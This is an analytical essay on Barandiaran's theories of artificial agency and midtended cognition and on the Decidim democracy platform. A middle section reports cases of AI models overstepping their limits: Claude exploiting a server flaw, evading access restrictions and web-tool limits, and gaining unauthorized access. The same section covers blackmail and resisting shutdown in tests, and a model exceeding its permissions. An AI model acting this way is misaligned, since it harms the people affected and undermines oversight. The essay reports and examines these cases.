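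In *Artificial agency and large language models* (2024), Maud van Lier and Gorka Muñoz-Gil also conclude that the LLMs of the time were not agents, but they use a different threshold. They require an artificial agent's actions and goals to depend on its accessible history, its adaptable repertoire of behaviour and its environment, and to change these in turn. They suggest that adding memory and specialized modules might enable LLMs to meet this threshold. The threshold doesn't require precariousness, so ordinary engineering could meet it. An agent system that keeps records, learns new procedures and revises its goals would come close to being an agent by their criteria, but would still be an automaton by Barandiaran's.

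### The functionalist objection

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. For example, someone who reads that it will rain and knows what umbrellas are for takes one. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an LLM can draw this inference, and that on a functionalist view it is hard to deny that LLMs are agents. They object that such views are too liberal, because an action differs from an event. A person acts when they reach for a bicycle, but not when the wind blows them toward it.

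A functionalist can draw that distinction too. The reach depends on the person's goal and would change if someone moved the bicycle, while the push from the wind would not. Barandiaran's own work with Rama makes the objection harder to dismiss. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries another approach responds to failure the way they say goal-directed behaviour must. It is not obvious what more we would learn about the agent's behaviour if we knew that it would fall apart if it stopped acting.

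Suppose also that medicine made a person's body indestructible. She would surely still act for reasons. Barandiaran could answer that her habits and commitments would remain precarious, so she would still have an identity to lose. But a functionalist could then imagine that those were secure too, and ask whether she had stopped being an agent. Barandiaran would have to say either that she had, or that nothing she did could matter to her anymore. The second answer is more believable, but it means that precariousness explains why goals matter to someone, not how a system pursues them. The functionalist's notion of agency seems to be enough for predicting what an AI system will do.

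### Is missing agency a safety feature?

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that an LLM's lack of agency might be "an intended safety feature". They reason that a system able to create its own norms might adopt its users' norms, but might also reject them and revolt. They consider such autonomous agents the most powerful assistants and also the most dangerous. It is doubtful that the lack of agency was intended, since by their own account engineers first designed this kind of network for tasks such as translation and discovered its wider abilities later.

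This would be good news only if a machine without agency could do long and useful work, and the authors left open whether it could. In the benchmarks they cite, LLM-based agents scored far below people. They also worried that mistakes would accumulate without a person to catch them. If each step of a task independently has a 98% chance of success, a 50-step task has only about a 36% chance of being completed without a mistake.

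Since then, AI agents have become able to do much longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for a task that the AI has a given chance of completing, usually 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It measures difficulty, not how long the AI runs by itself. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's newest report is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the journalist Hamza Faisal (2026) writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

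The authors expected agent systems to make up for their lack of purpose with redundancy, by generating many plans in parallel or very long chains of reasoning. METR found that, on the software tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. This doesn't measure how much computing each action needs, but taking fewer actions doesn't look like large-scale trial and error.

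Results are weaker on work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the time horizon estimated from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate, is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in data on its own internal work.

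Newsroom America also reports an explanation for this weakness. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. One could instead attribute the weakness to missing agency, on the grounds that good judgment requires caring how things turn out, but the training explanation is simpler. If better training closes the gap, the weakness was not due to a lack of agency in Barandiaran's sense.

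The same systems also do things nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude, some of it on US government websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

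None of this requires Claude to have norms of its own. Anthropic had reported more serious incidents in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes those incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In Barandiaran's terms, the output was still purpose-structured but had gone outside its bounds.

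Other cases look more like revolt. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. In earlier tests with invented scenarios, models resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and says newer models no longer blackmail anyone.

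If Anthropic is right, this is an example of purpose-structured behaviour, because the model reproduced the way a creature defends its life, although it isn't alive. That supports Barandiaran and Almendros's description of LLMs, but it weakens their suggestion about safety, because a person being blackmailed is little safer if the blackmailer has no norms of its own. A machine can also resist being switched off without valuing its survival, because it can't finish the task it was given once it is off.

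Training seems to make a large difference to such behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their permissions when faced with a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that either model maintains itself in Barandiaran's sense, so autonomous agency can't explain the difference.

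This evidence shows that a system can complete long tasks and behave harmfully without meeting the 2009 definition. The definition could still be right, because neither ability is one of its three conditions. The evidence also leaves open whether an autonomous agent would be even more dangerous. Developers can retrain an LLM that oversteps, and nothing is at stake for the LLM when its old weights are replaced. A system whose norms came from its own continued existence might have a reason to resist retraining, whatever its task. Nobody has built a capable system of this kind to compare with LLMs, though Barandiaran and Almendros think changes to the current design could bring machines closer to it.

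## How does generative AI change human intentions, and who should govern it?

A system with no intentions of its own can still contribute to a person's intentions. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) begin with a conversation at a conference. You are telling colleagues that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but you can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse". You use it to finish the sentence, which expresses an opinion you already held, even though someone else supplied the word.

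Generative AI can now contribute as a colleague would while people write, draw or program. Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo, a philosopher in the same research group, call this midtended cognition, meaning creation in which another system's contributions become part of a person's own intentional process and the person keeps some sense of authorship. The name combines "intended" with "extended", and the idea developed from a passage in *Transforming Agency*.

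### Why existing theories don't quite fit

Extended cognition is the thesis that tools outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998 with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers the address. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. They required such a tool to be trustworthy, reliable and easy to reach. A notebook meets these conditions partly because it is passive and contains only what Otto wrote.

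Lambros Malafouris argues that a pot takes shape as the potter's hands move and the clay yields or resists, rather than from a finished design she imposes on it. Still, the clay has no tendency of its own to become a pot. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements, using the history of pottery and the style of her earlier work.

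This makes it harder to tell whose work the result is. When a simple tool is so easy to use that we stop noticing it, it is usually because the tool responds only to us, as a cane does to a blind man. Pérez-Verdugo's counterexample is a smart racket that may feel like part of a player's arm, yet changes her strokes in ways she isn't fully aware of.

Theories of social cognition allow for a partner who contributes, but enactivists think a real conversation takes two autonomous agents, and an LLM isn't one. The paper compares an LLM's purpose-structured output to road signs, which slow traffic near schools without understanding anything. An AI trained on traffic data could lay out new signs that also served a purpose, and it wouldn't understand them either.

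A defender of extended cognition could fairly reply that words often come to mind unbidden and we then accept or reject them. We count this as part of thinking, so it shouldn't matter if a word comes from a machine. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo could answer that no company trains a person's memory. That difference is real, but it concerns whose purposes shape the suggestion more than how the person thinks.

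### The definition and its two loops

The definition of midtention involves a person X, a generative system Y and a product Z. Midtention occurs when Y's contributions become a constitutive part of X's intentional making of Z, and X keeps some sense of agency or authorship over Z. Y doesn't have to be a machine, since jazz musicians who improvise together do something similar for one another.

The authors describe the process as two loops. The A loop runs through the writer, who types, reads what she has typed, and goes on from there. The B loop runs through the model as it generates text token by token. Both loops can run at once without midtention, for example if the model fills a side panel that the writer never reads. They become nested when she accepts a suggestion. If she types "his writing is too", the model offers "abstruse", and she keeps it, her next thought and the model's next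 prediction both start from a sentence containing that word.

She may accept it because she was about to use that word, or would have found it with more time or reading. The authors also mention less flattering reasons, such as laziness or fear that her own work is worse than the AI's.

### How much the system reads, and how finely it intervenes

Two scales describe how closely the person and the system work together. One is width, which is how much context the system draws on. At level 0 it reads only the last word, at level 1 the previous sentence, and at level 2 the whole text. Level 3 adds other documents, such as the writer's notes and the papers she plans to cite. Level 4 covers everything she has ever written and read.

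Depth is how finely the system's contributions are mixed with the person's. The units are finished products at level 0, sentences or musical phrases at level 1, and words or notes at level 2. Level 3 covers details we rarely notice, such as single letters. Level 4 reaches the body's sense of its own position, and level 5 reaches the neurons. The authors call the shallow end conversation, the deepest end "introtension", and the range between them midtention.

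| Case | Depth | Width | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes a full draft | 0 | 2 if it sees only the current text, 3 with background documents, 4 with all of the user's writing | Conversation |
| Live text completion | 2, or 3 if it works letter by letter | 1 or 2 for most simple tools, higher with personal data | Midtention |
| A brain implant that adds to neural activity | 5 | Depends on the data behind it | Introtension |

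An implant that only reads brain signals to move a cursor wouldn't belong in the last row, because it doesn't generate anything. Completion tools can also be hard to classify. A tool that suggests one word at a time is clearly midtended, but suggesting whole sentences is close to conversation.

The paper suggested that midtention might not spread far, since AI seemed to be showing "signs of fatigue and plateauing". AI has kept progressing since then, and Hamza Faisal's 2026 article reports that the tasks it can finish have kept getting longer. But this progress doesn't necessarily mean more midtention. The paper's closest real example of midtention was code completion, and a programmer who instead hands the whole task to an AI agent has moved from depth 2 to depth 0.

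### Is the machine part of the person?

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark argues that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems, which include non-biological resources. He thinks people have always done this and AI continues it, which should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) similarly argues that an AI can become part of a user's mind if the two adapt to each other and the AI both does the job of a mental process and affects what the user does. Anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism or name something that such an AI lacks.

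Barandiaran would reject functionalism. He could also say that the AI lacks purposes of its own, but that isn't enough by itself, because Otto's notebook lacks them too.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a different objection. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but a careful user checks what an LLM writes, so by the original conditions a well-used LLM is "consulted, not extended". This seems right for a full draft, which the user has time to read carefully. It is less clear for live completion, where she may accept dozens of words a minute. The smaller each contribution is, the more she has to trust the LLM as Otto trusts his notebook, although she has less reason to.

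The person and the machine may also form a new agent together. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, applies the 2009 conditions to such pairs and concludes that they can meet all three. She argues that when a person and a device continuously affect each other, they form a system that has its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to it. She draws on Fred Cummins, who reconsidered the example of the kitten warmed by its mother. If we treat the cat family as one system, the warming comes from inside that system and benefits it.

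Tomczyk concedes that a person and device together meet the conditions for agency because of the living person, so it seems simpler to call the person the agent and the device a tool. The device also isn't precarious, since a laptop doesn't decay when its owner leaves the room. Tomczyk's argument that groups can be agents is more promising, since a group dissolves if its members stop communicating. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo keep the person as the only true agent.

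### Does a sense of authorship make it yours?

Suppose you are wearing AI glasses in a restaurant. You tell the waiter you would like a fresh white wine with the fish, "like …", and a voice in your ear says "Txakoli Generative", a Basque white wine. The system has scanned the wine list and has data on your tastes, and you may have tried this wine before. You order it without knowing that its maker paid for the suggestion.

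You might feel that the choice was yours, just as the speaker at the conference felt that "abstruse" was her word. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that this feeling doesn't guarantee authenticity. They suggest that greater width may help, because a system that knows someone's whole history can produce work closer to her own. But they also recognize that the company tuning the system could tune it to an investor's products without her knowledge.

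Another possible test is whether the person would have refused a bad suggestion. The speaker already had an opinion of Deleuze and would have refused "childish". The diner had no wine in mind, and according to the paper, two others on the list might have suited her just as well. The wine passes this test, yet something is still wrong. A better test is whether the person would keep their choice after learning why they were given that suggestion and not another. The speaker surely would, but the diner might not.

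Barandiaran's earlier work suggests testing whether the choice fits the network of habits that the person maintains. This test doesn't rely on feelings, but its weakness is that habits change, so someone who follows paid suggestions for ten years will have habits that fit those suggestions.

The authors fear an "intention economy", in which generative AI companies would sell access to the process by which people work out what they want, much as social media companies sell access to their attention. Their two examples are imaginary. One involves wine, and the other is a writing assistant that recommends references from universities that have bought a marketing package. The argument rests on the history of social media, where companies first built up users and trust and only later looked for ways to profit from them. Requiring companies to label paid suggestions would help in the wine example,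 but it is hard to see how anyone could label a single word in a sentence.

### What happens to people's skills?

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo ask whether midtention will weaken creativity, much as cars led people to move less and calculators made them worse at arithmetic. The evidence on AI and thinking skills is mixed. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* describes a randomized study in which students using ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert. But the ChatGPT group did much less to monitor and regulate their own thinking. The article also cites research in which AI had small to medium positive effects on higher-order thinking, for example by giving repeated feedback or helping people compare options.

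The type of work people hand over to AI may matter more than how closely the AI works with them. *The extended hollowed mind* distinguishes looking things up, which is often sensible to hand over, from putting ideas together, which is how people learn to reason. By this standard, a writer loses little practice in reasoning when she accepts a suggested word but could lose a lot when she accepts a full draft, even though a full draft is at the shallow end of the depth scale.

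*Doom Researching* (2026), a paper about people who keep asking AI questions without producing anything, describes evidence that ideas become slightly more alike when many people use similar systems. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo worry that a culture dependent on AI might eventually produce too little original work for the AI to learn from. They also see an opportunity for writers, who can treat the AI's suggestion as the predictable choice and deliberately write something different.

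### Decidim

Only a few large companies can afford to develop the most capable generative AI, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast this with public libraries and public education. Barandiaran had already spent years on an alternative way to run digital infrastructure. He co-founded Decidim (Catalan for "we decide"), a free platform that cities and other organizations use to make decisions with their residents or members.

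*Decidim, a Technopolitical Network for Participatory Democracy* (Barandiaran, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2024) traces the Decidim project to the 15M movement, which occupied Spanish squares in 2011. Candidates from the political movements that followed won Barcelona's city election in 2015. The city first adapted software from Madrid, then launched Decidim in early 2017. Barandiaran coordinated the city council's directorate for democratic innovation from 2016 to 2018, and the book lists him as a member of Decidim's coordination committee. Barandiaran, Calleja-López and Monterde wrote the project's white paper, *Decidim* (2018), which the project's documentation still uses as an overview.

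The book calls the project "technopolitical" because it treats technology and politics as shaping each other, which makes the design of a platform already a political decision. In a typical budgeting process, residents meet to discuss what their district needs, and a survey turns the results into categories. Residents then propose projects, comment on them and vote on how to spend the money. Afterwards, anyone can check the city's progress on the winning projects.

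Anyone may use, copy and modify Decidim's code, under a licence that keeps it open. Organizations that use the platform must also accept a "social contract", which requires them to show what happened to each proposal, explain any rejections, respond on time, and never sell personal data. Public institutions provide most of the funding, but since 2019 an independent Decidim Association has controlled the code and the trademark, and its general assembly has the final say on the project's direction. The wider community, called Metadecidim, uses its own copy of the platform to discuss how to develop Decidim.

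The authors describe a network of people that produces software, which in turn sustains the network. This resembles Barandiaran's account of a cell, whose processes keep one another going. The network receives city funding from outside, just as a cell takes in food. The comparison fits Tomczyk's view of groups better than her view of people with devices, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that Decidim's community is an agent.

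By June 2023, Barcelona's platform had more than 120,000 registered participants. They had made 31,261 proposals, and 14,425 (about 46%) had become public policy. These figures don't show how many the council would have adopted anyway. The proposals had received 258,866 votes of support, or only about eight each on average. The abstract of *Decidim, a Technopolitical Network for Participatory Democracy* gives worldwide totals of more than 500 institutions and over three million users. The book also cites over 3.5 million registrations by the people of Brazil, so Brazil's national platform seems to account for most of the users.

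These figures come from the project and measure activity, not the quality of decisions. In the book, the authors acknowledge that participants have to trust whoever administers their platform and have little freedom to use it in ways the administrators didn't plan. An institution could also use it to look democratic without changing anything, which the authors call "participatory washing". They say that no platform can fix democracy without greater social and economic equality.

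Solera Navarro (2025) reviewed the book favourably on the whole, but she criticizes the authors for accepting without question that their code is hosted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. She also finds some of their ideas "barely sketched", including their proposal for AI as a commons.

### Could people govern AI in the same way?

In a 2023 interview with Democracy Technologies, Barandiaran called ChatGPT "the privatised product of a social corpus", because it depends on texts and mathematics that many people created. This alone is a weak argument for public control. Medicines and novels also build on shared knowledge, but few people think the public should therefore run every publisher. The idea of midtention gives him a stronger argument. If a system takes part in forming people's intentions, those people have good reason to want a say in whose purposes it serves, whoever made it.

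Barandiaran doesn't think regulation is enough. In the same interview, he compared it to letting companies paint the future of humanity as long as they stay within a frame. He wants people to decide together what that future should be.

Barandiaran's own programme predates ChatGPT. In *Artificial Democratic Life*, Barandiaran (2019) proposed infrastructure to improve democratic life, using ideas from artificial life, the field that simulates living systems. He later compared this approach to permaculture, in which a gardener lets birds eat the snails instead of using poison. For example, a platform could, without AI, find groups of participants who never talk to one another and put them in touch. He also mentions an Icelandic experiment by Robert Bjarnason, in which a program combines and alters people's proposals and people select the ones they like.

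AI could also write proposals. Barandiaran imagines a woman who has a car accident on a badly lit street. Her AI agent detects her anger and automatically submits a proposal for better lighting. Unless she adopted the proposal as hers, it wouldn't be midtention by his own later definition, and a council that counted it would be counting something she never intended. The Decidim book warns that automated participants could destroy a democratic community, and calls for stronger identity checks. It also considers, with reservations, letting AI delegates act for people who can recall them at any time.

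The book's most ambitious suggestion is that people could use Decidim to steer AI. It cites Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should learn human goals from feedback instead of pursuing a fixed goal, and argues that people can only evaluate and carry out such an approach properly through democracy. A platform can collect the feedback, but someone has to act on it. In Barcelona, the council that ran the platform also controlled the budget, but a Decidim assembly has no such power over an AI company.

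Open models, which anyone can download and run, would give a community more control, but Barandiaran's example, Llama, exists because Meta trained it and chose to release it. Models are also much harder to inspect than ordinary software such as Decidim, whose code a programmer can read to see how it counts votes. Nobody can tell whose wine a model will recommend by reading its billions of weights.
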